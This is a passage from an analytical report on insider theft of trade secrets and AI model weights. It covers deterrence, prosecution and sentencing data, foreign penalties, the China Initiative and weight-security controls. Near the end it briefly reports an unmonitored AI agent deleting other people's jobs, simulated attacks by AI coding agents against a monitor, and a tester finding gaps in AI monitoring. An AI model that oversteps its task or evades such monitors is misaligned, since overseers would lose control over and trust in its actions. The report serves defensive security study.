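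The punishments in these surveys are mostly ones an employer imposes, such as a reprimand or dismissal. They mean little to someone about to leave the company, as most of the thieves CERT studied were. An engineer who plans to move abroad may also worry less about the courts.

D'Arcy and Hovav found in 2009 that training and monitoring deterred employees less if they were computer-savvy or often worked away from the office. Both descriptions fit many AI engineers. Computer-savvy employees may be better at avoiding detection, or may know how little the company monitors.

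Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) urge security researchers to examine the basic assumptions of deterrence theory before applying it to a new setting. One assumption that fits office rule-breaking is that the employee will stay at the company, within the employer's reach and among colleagues who disapprove. An employee who has been recruited for a foreign job and has a buyer for the secret will soon be beyond the employer's reach and away from those colleagues.

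Feldman's experiments apply best to engineers who change jobs within the same industry and are unsure what they may take with them. Suppose ten engineers at a company would take files, eight casually and two under a plan agreed with a foreign recruiter. A clear warning at the exit interview, backed by the new employer, might stop half of the casual copiers but neither of the planners. Thefts would fall from ten to six, a good result for a company with thousands of moderately valuable documents. But if both planners have access to the same file of model weights, the company would still lose it.

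## Enforcement statistics and the effects of stronger laws

According to the public record, American prosecutors bring few trade-secret cases, win most of them and usually obtain short sentences. South Korea and Taiwan have raised their penalties sharply. It is hard to tell whether harsher laws reduce theft, because nobody has a count of thefts.

### The chance of prosecution and prison in the United States

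*§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* (2020), a chapter of a law book, lists 206 prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act between late 1996 and 2019, 188 for theft of trade secrets and 18 for economic espionage. The average rose only slightly, from 8.4 a year in 1997–2007 to 9.4 a year in 2008–2019. Prosecutors brought 16 cases in 2002, the most in any year, and only three in 2016.

*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), a study by attorney Andrew Chongseh Kim with the Chinese American organisation Committee of 100, counted 276 defendants in 190 cases up to 2020. The average number of defendants per year rose from 9.7 between 1996 and 2009 to 16.3 in the first three years of the first Trump administration. By August 2026, TRAC, a centre at Syracuse University that collects federal enforcement data, showed only six prosecutions and three convictions for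 theft of trade secrets in that fiscal year.

These counts leave out thieves whom prosecutors charged only with other crimes, such as wire fraud or computer misuse. But a broader count also suggests that trade-secret cases are rare. Semisch (2019), in *What Does Federal Economic Crime Really Look Like?*, sorted the 6,068 people sentenced under the main federal guideline for theft and fraud in fiscal 2017 by type of crime. Only eight were in the intellectual property category, though the sorting rules may have put some trade-secret thieves in other categories.

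The engineer would need to know how many thefts there are to turn such counts into a probability. If insiders commit 260 thefts a year and prosecutors charge 13 people, the chance of a charge is 5%. If insiders commit 2,600, it is 0.5%. Both figures are slightly too high, because some defendants are outsiders. As Hanley and colleagues noted, organisations handle most insider incidents internally, so the number of thefts is probably several times the number that reach any court.

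Most people charged with trade-secret theft are convicted of a crime. In the cases that had ended, Kim found that 70% of defendants were convicted of trade-secret theft and another 13% only of other crimes, such as fraud or lying to investigators. The remaining 16% were acquitted or had all charges dropped.

Convicted defendants do not always go to prison. About half of those with Western names did, with an average sentence of 12 months, compared with three-quarters of those with Asian names, whose average was 23 months. Weighting the two groups by size gives an imprisonment rate of about 60% and an average sentence of about 17 months. *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition* (Lifhits, 2024) reports that a federal judge observed at a 2018 hearing that the "vast, vast majority" of sentences under the statute fell between zero and 24 months.

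If the engineer accepts the 5% estimate, their expected prison term is about three weeks (5% × an 83% chance of conviction × an average sentence of 17 months). They could also lose their job and reputation if arrested.

Kim's data also show that only one of 249 defendants released on bail fled the country. But prosecutors had announced charges against 17 people who were already out of reach, and that figure excludes anyone whose indictment was still secret. Engineers who escape punishment by going abroad therefore mostly leave before prosecutors charge them, as Weibao Wang of Apple did.

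### How the guidelines turn a secret's value into months

The US Sentencing Guidelines give each crime a number called the *offence level*, and a table converts that number into a range of months in prison. Theft of trade secrets starts at level 6. The financial loss can then add as many as 30 levels, far more than any other factor.

Sending a stolen trade secret abroad raises the offense level by two. Intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government raises it by four instead, to a minimum of 14, according to JD Supra. Before the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 771* took effect in 2013, the increase for helping a foreign government was two levels.

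The table below shows the advisory sentencing ranges for a first offender who sent a trade secret to a private company abroad. It uses the U.S. Sentencing Commission's (2026) loss thresholds, effective 1 November 2026, and leaves out other adjustments, such as the reduction for pleading guilty.

| Loss | Levels added for loss | Total level | Advisory range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 0 to 6 months |
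| $600,000 | 12 | 20 | 33 to 41 months |
| $12 million | 18 | 26 | 63 to 78 months |
| $100 million | 24 | 32 | 121 to 151 months |
| $1 billion | 30 | 38 | 235 to 293 months |

The statutory maximum for a single count of theft is 120 months, so the last two ranges matter only if there are several counts. Judges can also depart from the range.

The new thresholds made some sentences lighter. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News*, a $12 million loss used to add 20 levels. That would have put the range in the table at 78 to 97 months. The commission was adjusting for inflation, since a dollar in 2014 bought as much as $1.36 did in 2025. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 2026 Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment* estimates that 1,680 of the people sentenced in fiscal 2024 for all the affected crimes would have received shorter sentences under the new rules.

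### Why disputed value leads to short sentences

The guidelines count the actual loss or the intended loss, whichever is greater. A company that recovers its files quickly may have lost nothing, so prosecutors usually have to rely on intended loss. Since 2015, the guidelines have defined this as the financial harm that the defendant "purposely sought to inflict". Most thieves want to gain something for themselves and never think of a figure for the victim's loss.

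Yihao Pu copied trading software from financial firms, and investigators found a plan to start a hedge fund in China. The trial judge set the loss at $12 million, the estimated cost of developing the files. The advisory sentencing range was 87 to 108 months, but the judge gave Pu 36 months. In 2016, an appeals court rejected the loss calculation because prosecutors had no evidence that Pu meant the firms to lose that amount. Both sides then agreed that there was no loss, and the judge halved the sentence to 18 months.

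The court contrasted Pu with someone who steals a credit card with a $20,000 limit and is caught before using it. If there is evidence that the thief planned to spend up to the limit, the intended loss is $20,000. A stolen trade secret has no comparable limit that a court could use to calculate the intended loss.

Yu Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, took about 200 documents while setting up a company in China that received Chinese government funding. Nobody disputed that GlaxoSmithKline had suffered no actual loss, according to the appeals court's opinion on FindLaw. Prosecutors put the intended loss at more than $550 million, while the defence put it at zero. The judge agreed with the defence and sentenced Xue to eight months in prison.

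Lifhits describes how courts measured loss in other cases:

| Defendant | How the court measured the loss | Loss | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan Shi, drilling materials | Profits the victim would lose to a new competitor | $1 million | 16 months |
| Xiaorong You, coatings for drink cans | Seven years of expected sales in China | $121.8 million | 168 months, which an appeals court threw out |
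| Yanjun Xu, aircraft engines | 1% of the victim's worldwide business | $50 million | 240 months |

Xu was a Chinese intelligence officer, not an insider, which may explain his sentence better than the loss does. In You's case, the appeals court objected that the trial judge had relied on market estimates he called speculative, and had used sales while claiming to use profits. Shi's advisory range was 78 to 97 months, but the judge gave him a much shorter sentence, partly because he thought loss was given too much weight.

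The same problem would be more extreme with stolen model weights. Suppose a company spent $1 billion training a model and an engineer sends the weights to a private company abroad. If the judge accepts the training cost as the intended loss, the guideline range is 235 to 293 months, subject to the ten-year maximum for each count. If the judge requires proof that the engineer intended the company to lose $1 billion and finds none, the range is zero to six months. The higher range might frighten a cautious engineer, but an overconfident one can easily find a lawyer's article about the lower range.

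Lifhits proposes dropping the loss calculation in these cases. Sending a secret abroad would carry a fixed starting offense level, which would rise if the thief intended to help a foreign power or if the technology was important to national security. This would make a long sentence more predictable, and thieves would no longer get shorter sentences because the owner caught them early. It would not make detection or prosecution more likely.

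### Higher penalties in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea has a special law for industrial technology. Until 2020, leaking a "national core technology" abroad carried up to 15 years in prison. An amendment that year set a minimum of three years. In 2024, the sentencing commission raised the longest term it recommends for such leaks to 18 years, and a 2025 amendment raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million).

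Korean courts had been lenient. Of 33 first trials under the industrial technology law in 2021, about 61% ended in acquittal and 27% in a suspended sentence, according to court statistics cited by the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby that argued for longer sentences in 2023. For leaks of trade secrets abroad, the average prison term in 2022 was 14.9 months, close to the American average. The seven-year terms for Samsung's former employees are well above what Korean courts used to impose. A three-year minimum does not guarantee prison, because Korean judges can suspend sentences of up to three years.

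In 2013, Taiwan amended its Trade Secrets Act to add prison terms of up to five years for most thefts and one to ten years if the thief intended to use the secret abroad. In 2022, it amended the National Security Act to cover trade secrets involving "national core key technologies". Stealing one of these secrets for a foreign power now carries five to twelve years, and stealing one for use abroad carries three to ten. The TSMC case was the first prosecution under the 2022 rules, so it is too early for statistics on how courts usually apply them.

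Recorded cases have risen in South Korea since the penalties went up. Police reported 12 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. Police and companies were also looking harder, so the increase doesn't show that the tougher law failed. Suppose 100 thefts take place each year and police uncover 10% of them. If a new law cuts thefts to 70 while better policing raises the detection rate to 30%, recorded cases rise from 10 to 21 even though there are fewer thefts.

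The opposite mistake is just as easy. If prosecutors lose interest or companies stop reporting, cases fall even if theft is increasing.

### Comparing states with different laws

Comparing American states is a better way to study legal changes, because their courts and legislatures have changed the rules at different times. Much of this research concerns the *inevitable disclosure doctrine*, under which a court may temporarily bar an employee from working for a rival because the new job would inevitably lead the employee to reveal the old employer's secrets. The employer does not have to show that the employee copied anything.

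In the best-known case, PepsiCo sued William Redmond, a manager who knew its plans for sports drinks and had accepted a job at Quaker Oats, the maker of the rival drink Gatorade. In 1995, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months.

Unlike the threat of prison, the doctrine removes the opportunity to use a secret by keeping the employee out of the job where it would be useful. In the economic model, this lowers s, the chance that a theft pays off. The doctrine also restricts honest employees who would not have misused the secret. California's courts rejected it in 2002, so the many AI companies based there cannot rely on it under state law. A court order of this kind would also do little to stop an engineer who is moving to China.

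*Corporate social responsibility as a defense against knowledge spillovers* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2019) examines how companies responded when a state's courts rejected the doctrine, making it easier for employees to join rivals. Courts in 14 states did this between 1991 and 2013. The study uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares how companies' behavior changed in those states with how it changed over the same period in states where the law stayed the same.

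Maryland, for example, rejected the doctrine in a 2004 ruling, and Pennsylvania did not. Suppose companies' average score on some measure rises from 1.3 to 1.8 in Maryland after 2004, and from 1.3 to 1.6 in Pennsylvania. The national economy or a change in fashion could explain the rise of 0.3 that both states share. The remaining 0.2 in Maryland is the estimated effect of the ruling. The method assumes that without the ruling, the scores in both states would have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if they were doing so before it.

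The study measured corporate social responsibility using a ratings firm's scores for how well a company treated its employees, customers, local communities and the environment. It used 30,216 observations, each covering one company in one year. After a rejection, companies' scores rose by 13% to 19%. They showed no sign of rising in the year before the ruling, and most of the increase came at least a year after it. Spending on research and development did not change significantly.

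The researchers attribute this to companies trying to win their employees' loyalty when they have weaker legal protection. The finding suggests that managers took the doctrine seriously as a protection, but not that employees stole more after it disappeared. Companies might also have treated their staff better because rivals could poach them more easily.

Flammer and Kacperczyk tested part of the explanation in two experiments, with 585 students and 459 online workers. Participants imagined that they had left a company with a valuable secret client list and had to run a marketing campaign for a rival. They could use the old employer's list, the rival's shorter list or both. Only some participants read that the old employer was socially responsible.

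| | Old employer not described as responsible | Old employer described as responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Students who left the secret list alone | 29% | 40% |
| Online workers who left it alone | 51% | 65% |

When asked to explain their choice, about 30% of participants mentioned loyalty, trust or ethics, and only 10% mentioned legal consequences. This fits Feldman's finding that trade-secret law influences engineers more through their moral views than through fear. But the participants could not go to prison for their choices, so they had less reason to think about the law than a real thief would. Using a client list is also easier to rationalise than using a copied processor design.

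The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that states adopted at different times, gave companies clearer rights to sue. In *Law and Innovation* (2017), the economist Ivan Png found that adoption was associated with more research spending among larger manufacturers and in high-technology industries. Companies may invest more when they expect to keep the results to themselves.

The results for inevitable disclosure are less favourable to strict laws. Flammer and Kacperczyk cite several studies, including one by Png and Sampsa Samila, as evidence that the doctrine makes skilled employees less likely to move between companies. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay examined inventors' patents in *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2018) and found that innovation suffered in states that adopted the doctrine. They found no support for their expectation that inventors who moved less would combine fewer ideas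 from different companies. Their results fit better with the idea that inventors have less reason to build an impressive public record when they can't easily use it to get another job. Part of the fall in patents may also have come from companies keeping more inventions secret rather than inventing less.

None of these studies measured theft. If fewer engineers change jobs, fewer will have the chance to take files to a rival, and CERT's cases suggest that many thefts happen when people change jobs. But a fall in mobility also means fewer honest moves. If a law prevents 100 engineers from changing jobs and two of them would have taken secrets, it prevents two thefts and holds back 98 people who had done nothing wrong. The data would show the same fall in mobility if none of the 100 had planned to steal.

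The studies also concern civil law, comparing how easily a company can sue or obtain an injunction, so they provide almost no evidence about the effect of longer prison sentences. The federal criminal law took effect in every state at once, so there are no unaffected states to use for comparison.

### The China Initiative

The most ambitious American attempt to increase enforcement was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to identify and prosecute people who stole trade secrets, hacked or committed economic espionage for China's benefit.

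The government had serious reasons for it. US trade officials estimated that Chinese theft of intellectual property cost American companies $225 billion to $600 billion a year, according to The Washington Times (2019). The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is, but even a small fraction of it would be a large loss. In Kim's data, 46% of defendants allegedly stole for people or organisations in China. Lifhits describes Chinese recruitment programmes that offer researchers money and laboratories in return for bringing technology to China. Some of the programmes' contracts require participants to hide the arrangement from their American employers.

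Most of the initiative's charges did not allege theft or attempted theft, according to Kim. Prosecutors brought many cases against university scientists for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions, although only 3% of cases under the Economic Espionage Act involved secrets from academic or government research institutions. Academics publish most of what they find, so they have few trade secrets to steal.

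Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts and a member of the initiative's steering committee, defended the fear that official inquiries into scientists' foreign ties had caused. "You want a little bit of fear out there," he said in 2020. This is general deterrence, but it deterred people from working with Chinese colleagues, which is usually legal, as well as from hiding such work.

Several of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, after concluding that they could not prove it. Similar cases had failed before the initiative began. In 2015, prosecutors accused the physicist Xiaoxing Xi of sending China the design of a restricted device, then dropped the case when the drawings turned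 out to show a different one. They also dropped all charges against Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, a week before her trial, as *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* recounts.

When the Justice Department ended the initiative, Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice. But he accepted that grouping the cases under this name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department continued to prosecute thefts for China's benefit, including Linwei Ding's.

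### Evidence of unequal treatment

Kim's study covers the Economic Espionage Act as a whole, not just the China Initiative. Court records do not give a defendant's ethnicity, so he inferred it from names.

| | Western names | Asian names |
|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of lying to investigators or a similar offence | 11% | 26% |
| Sent to prison, if convicted | 51% | 75% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 23 months |
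| Denied bail | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Justice Department issued a press release about the charges | 51% | 80% |

The first row is the strongest evidence of bias. If prosecutors demanded equally good evidence against everyone, they should fail about equally often whatever the defendant's name. They failed more than twice as often against people with Asian names, which suggests they charged some of these defendants on weaker evidence. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but it could have another cause, such as the difficulty of getting documents and witnesses from China. Kim also acknowledges that a failed prosecution does not prove the defendant was innocent.

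The difference in sentences is harder to interpret because the study could not control for how serious each crime was. Defendants with Asian names may have stolen more valuable secrets. They may also have been more likely to send them abroad, which adds two offence levels. For a first offender near the average sentence, two levels raise the range from 10–16 months to 15–21 months. That increase could explain only part of the gap.

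Uneven publicity may also weaken deterrence. In 42% of the cases, the alleged thief meant to benefit an American person or company. If the Justice Department mostly publicises thefts by people with Chinese names, an engineer with an English name who is about to take files to a local start-up may never learn that prosecutors charge people like him.

Unfair enforcement may also make employees less willing to help. An engineer of Chinese descent who expects investigators to suspect the wrong person may keep quiet about a colleague's odd behaviour.

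The campaign may have driven away some of the people whose knowledge the country wanted to keep. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, mostly at universities, between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey went out through an organisation that campaigns for Asian American scholars, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer.

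The researchers also tracked actual moves using the addresses on scientific papers, and found that more scientists of Chinese descent left after 2018. The pandemic, visa restrictions and better-paid jobs in China probably contributed. Those who left could lawfully take their general skills and experience with them, and an AI researcher's skills and experience may be worth more to a Chinese laboratory than many stolen documents.

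## Access controls on model weights: what they require and how far they have been tested

Model weights leave a company only if somebody copies a very large file. The company can therefore protect them in ways that would not work for most documents or for the know-how a researcher takes along when moving abroad.

### Why weights are easier to guard than documents

People can use a model without access to the file that contains its weights. Customers send questions to the company's servers and get answers back, and many of the company's own researchers can work the same way. The employees who need to handle the file are mainly those who train the model, move it between machines or maintain the servers that run it. By contrast, an engineer has to open a chip specification to work on the chip, and anyone who can read it can photograph it.

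A company can also keep weights on a limited set of servers, unlike design documents, which spread across laptops, email and shared folders. A popular model still needs many servers, however. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that it offered its best model directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Every data centre that runs the model adds people who work near a copy of the weights.

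The size of the file also helps, because a larger file takes longer to send out of the company's network. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending one at 100 megabits a second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the company limits outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

| Material | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A design document | 10 megabytes | Under 1 second | 80 seconds |
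| A folder like the one on Xiaolang Zhang's laptop | 40 gigabytes | 53 minutes | 3.7 days |
| Weights of a model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Weights of a larger model | 3 terabytes | 2.8 days | 278 days |

These figures are illustrative. Anthropic describes its weights only as "multi-terabyte" and does not publish its limits.

A limit of this kind slows a theft, which helps only if somebody is monitoring outgoing data. Suppose staff check the records once a week. At 1 megabit a second, no more than 8% of a one-terabyte file could leave between checks. At 100 megabits a second, the whole file could leave within a day, up to six days before the next check. Neither limit would protect the design document.

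### What each control does to an insider

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls on weights. Three mainly stop an outsider who has stolen a password: physical security keys, a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects commands from unapproved network locations. An insider already has a key and works from an approved location. The other seven can hinder employees as well. For example, only company-managed devices can connect to systems that contain weights, and the cloud software blocks anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control. Linwei Ding moved documents from Google to a personal cloud account, and this kind of block is meant to stop someone from doing the same with weights.

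Limiting access to employees who need it, known as least privilege, denies most staff the opportunity to steal. A company can go further with model weights by giving researchers tools that let them run the model without being able to read the weight file, as Anthropic planned to do in 2024. The plan also replaced permanent access with temporary access for a stated purpose. If 50 engineers each need the weights for two days a month, only three or four have access on an average day. All 50 could still request access, so this does less to stop a patient thief than the daily figure suggests.

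Under two-person approval, an engineer who wants access has to give a colleague a reason, and the colleague can refuse. A lone thief therefore needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse. If one employee in 1,000 would join a theft, a randomly chosen approver is very unlikely to be willing. The thief's odds improve if they can pick the approver, as some of the ambitious leaders in CERT's cases picked their recruits.

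Inattention is probably a bigger weakness than conspiracy. Anthropic's employees often have to approve commands before the company's AI coding tool can run them. Anthropic found these checks weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop reading closely. Even if approvers of access to weights behaved the same way and let through nine dishonest requests in ten, the rule would still leave a record of who asked and why, which makes punishment seem more certain.

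Encryption on a disk does not protect weights while a model is running, because the computer has to decrypt them first, and an administrator might then read them from its memory. *Confidential computing* is a way to prevent this. The processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area, and the system releases the key only if the machine is running approved software. This matters because few other controls restrain system administrators. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. They ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth, but somebody still has to design and build one. Neither was among the six measures they considered most cost-effective.

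Logging records who opened or moved the weights. It works much better when few people have a reason to touch them, because there are fewer routine events to sort through. Google's file-transfer software handled six million events a day. Anthropic's 2024 plan included decoys, including fake model weights. Nobody needs to open a decoy for work, so security staff can take every alarm seriously.

Vetting means checking people before they get access, and ideally again afterwards. A single check at hiring would miss most thieves if PERSEREC's defence department cases are typical. A later check might reveal new debts or an undeclared second job, such as Ding's.

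Exit reviews are a poor way to protect model weights, because a buyer could be running the model before the review happens. It makes more sense to end an engineer's access to the weights as soon as their work no longer requires it, and no later than when they give notice.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five groups by capability and describes the level of security a company would need against each. Many developers and policymakers have since used these levels as a shorthand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to techniques and design know-how.

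| Level | Attackers that security at this level should stop | What the 2026 extension adds for algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Established industry practice |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
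| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | Still stricter separation of people, information and systems |

Level 3 covers insiders, but a foreign agency can recruit an engineer, provide technical help and offer a job afterwards. A company that expects this has to plan for level 4 or 5, even if the thief is an ordinary employee.

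Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for an attacker to get algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted considered human methods, such as cultivating an employee, highly feasible for every group of attackers, even amateurs. Employees can also accidentally reveal an insight in a conversation or conference talk.

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. A rival who stole a year's worth of these improvements could therefore reach the same performance with roughly a third of the chips.

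RAND's main remedy is *compartmentalisation*, dividing a project so that few people know all of it. After the alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room, researchers said that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*). Compartmentalisation would reduce how much a hidden microphone could reveal from any one meeting, though it would not prevent the bugging.

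A company can aim for different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting insights first requires a suitable level of security for the weights, and then further measures. They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. That combination would restrict researchers less and concentrate effort on the asset that access controls protect best.

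### Which insiders the developers leave out

Anthropic has published more about insiders than its main competitors have. It applies safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to its most capable models. According to its February 2026 report, these should protect weights against criminals, activist hackers, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with advanced methods of attack.

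The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access instead of skill. A sophisticated insider is one who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Judge Chhabria called Ding's thefts "feeble", but an equally clumsy thief would count as sophisticated if his job let him request access to those systems. Anthropic's claim therefore covers employees who have no legitimate way to access the weights and leaves out those best placed to steal them.

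In May 2025, Anthropic widened this exclusion to cover any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Its policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards later that month. It described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers and predicted that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

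The company's next risk report, in August 2026, kept the exclusion. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on that document, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. These excluded attackers still face the second approver, the limits on outgoing data and the logs, but Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls would be enough to stop them.

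Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can greatly accelerate research in fields such as AI itself, it recommends that developers have security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 and be able to argue that even a malicious insider with the most access could do little to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. The company said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had reached the capability threshold for these recommendations, but it does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.

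Anthropic's reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that some precautions make sense only if competitors take them too, since a careful company might otherwise fall behind. The argument is stronger for slowing down development than for guarding weights. Thieves will want the best model whatever its developer's competitors do, and protecting it denies them something they cannot get elsewhere. But strict security slows research, so the company would be at a competitive disadvantage while most of the benefit went to others.

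Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its important development work and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". According to its safety roadmap, last updated in October 2026, the company aims to be close to this by January 2027 and to finish a broad strengthening of its systems by July 2027. It can revise these public goals and has already moved some of the dates.

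OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given less detail than Anthropic. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), requires safeguards that withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external". This is broader than Anthropic's claim, but it is an aim and doesn't define which insiders the current safeguards could stop. Google DeepMind's framework grades protection against weight theft by RAND's levels, but the passage on internal use that the paper quotes concerns a model that undermines human control, not an engineer who copies the model. Outsiders therefore can't rank the three companies' protection against insiders from their public statements, and a company that admits to a gap may be no weaker than one that doesn't mention it.

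### What outsiders have been able to check

Most outside reviews assess companies' written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, including commitments to prevent model theft. Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy, scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%. The reviewers warn that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, and they did not assess how good each commitment was.

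Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and an online critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, counts teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them. These companies own many of the machines that run Claude. Few of their staff have permission to open the weights, but many more may have physical or digital access to the hardware. Anthropic says it can stop corporate spies but excludes sophisticated insiders from that claim. How much the claim covers depends heavily on which group these staff belong to, and the public definitions don't make that clear.

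Redactions limit what reviewers can say. The August report again lists ten controls on weights, but the commentary notes that Anthropic removed caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic had good reason to do this, since a published list of weaknesses would help a thief. Independent reviewers could read the full version in confidence, but when the report appeared, the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic had not used its power to request an outside review of it.

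Anthropic's account of its incidents is more informative than its list of controls. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. No automatic monitoring covered the employee's use of AI or the agents that carried out the task. One of the agents deleted many of other people's jobs, apparently by mistake, and staff found out because the work had disappeared. An employee who used the same route to copy something would not have left that sign. Anthropic has since added blocks that would probably have prevented the deletion, but its later review of AI activity still does not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computers.

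### The record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, identified no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. None appears to have become public in the year since.

Weights have leaked in less serious ways. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody soon posted it online. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model that the customer had received early. These leaks show that people with authorised access will sometimes pass weights on. But both companies had already let the files leave their own servers, so the leaks provide little evidence of how well a company can guard weights that stay there.

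In the closest known case in 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used models that were not part of their work, but nobody took any weights. The contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key. The models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip that April and cut off the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, the company could end the contractors' use of the model at once, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

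The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the controls work. If each theft of weights had a 20% chance of becoming public, there would be a 51% chance that three thefts had all stayed secret, and an 11% chance that ten had. A long series of thefts is therefore unlikely, but a few could easily have happened without becoming public.

The true chance that a theft becomes public could easily be lower than 20%. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and Google needed 19 months and an outside tip to learn the extent of Ding's copying. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep it quiet, and a state that has the stolen weights has no reason to announce it.

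There may also have been few attempts to steal weights so far. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*, without access to the weights. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as developers make distillation harder and check their customers more closely. If Anthropic is right, a low number of past attempts would be a poor guide to the next few years, even if the record were complete.

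### Expert judgement and field tests

RAND's levels rest on expert judgement. For the 2026 extension, the researchers consulted specialists, reviewed the literature and looked for gaps in existing protection. Nobody has measured how often an insider can steal the weights from a company at level 3. The ranking by Gekker and colleagues is also opinion. They disclosed that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, and RAND had independent reviewers check the work for signs of bias.

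Expert judgment is a reasonable source of evidence when a field has no past incidents to study. Experts can tell a company that a shared password is dangerous before a theft occurs. They are less able to say whether a given set of controls would stop 50% or 99% of capable insiders, which a company needs to know when one theft is enough to lose control of the weights.

Some parts of the defences have been tested, though mostly against AI models. In an early trial, Anthropic's automatic monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks by AI coding agents. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group, then spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past the company's monitoring of its AI systems and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The second result deserves more weight because a person was looking for gaps, as a thief would. Anthropic also planned in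 2024 to have testers simulate insider attacks, but its February 2026 account of weight security gives no results from such tests.

A direct test would give trusted testers the access of an ordinary engineer and ask them to smuggle out a harmless file as large as the weights. Even if 20 attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 3% would take about 100 attempts, all failures. Testers also lack a real thief's years of preparation, although they may be better at breaking into computers.

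### Objections to strict controls

Security slows research, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the conflict is likely to be sharpest for algorithmic insights at levels 4 and 5, where companies would have to restrict everyday conversation and travel. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that networks with no outside connection were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Measures such as a second approver slow research much less, because most researchers never need the weights file. Levels 1 and 2 also require little beyond normal good practice.

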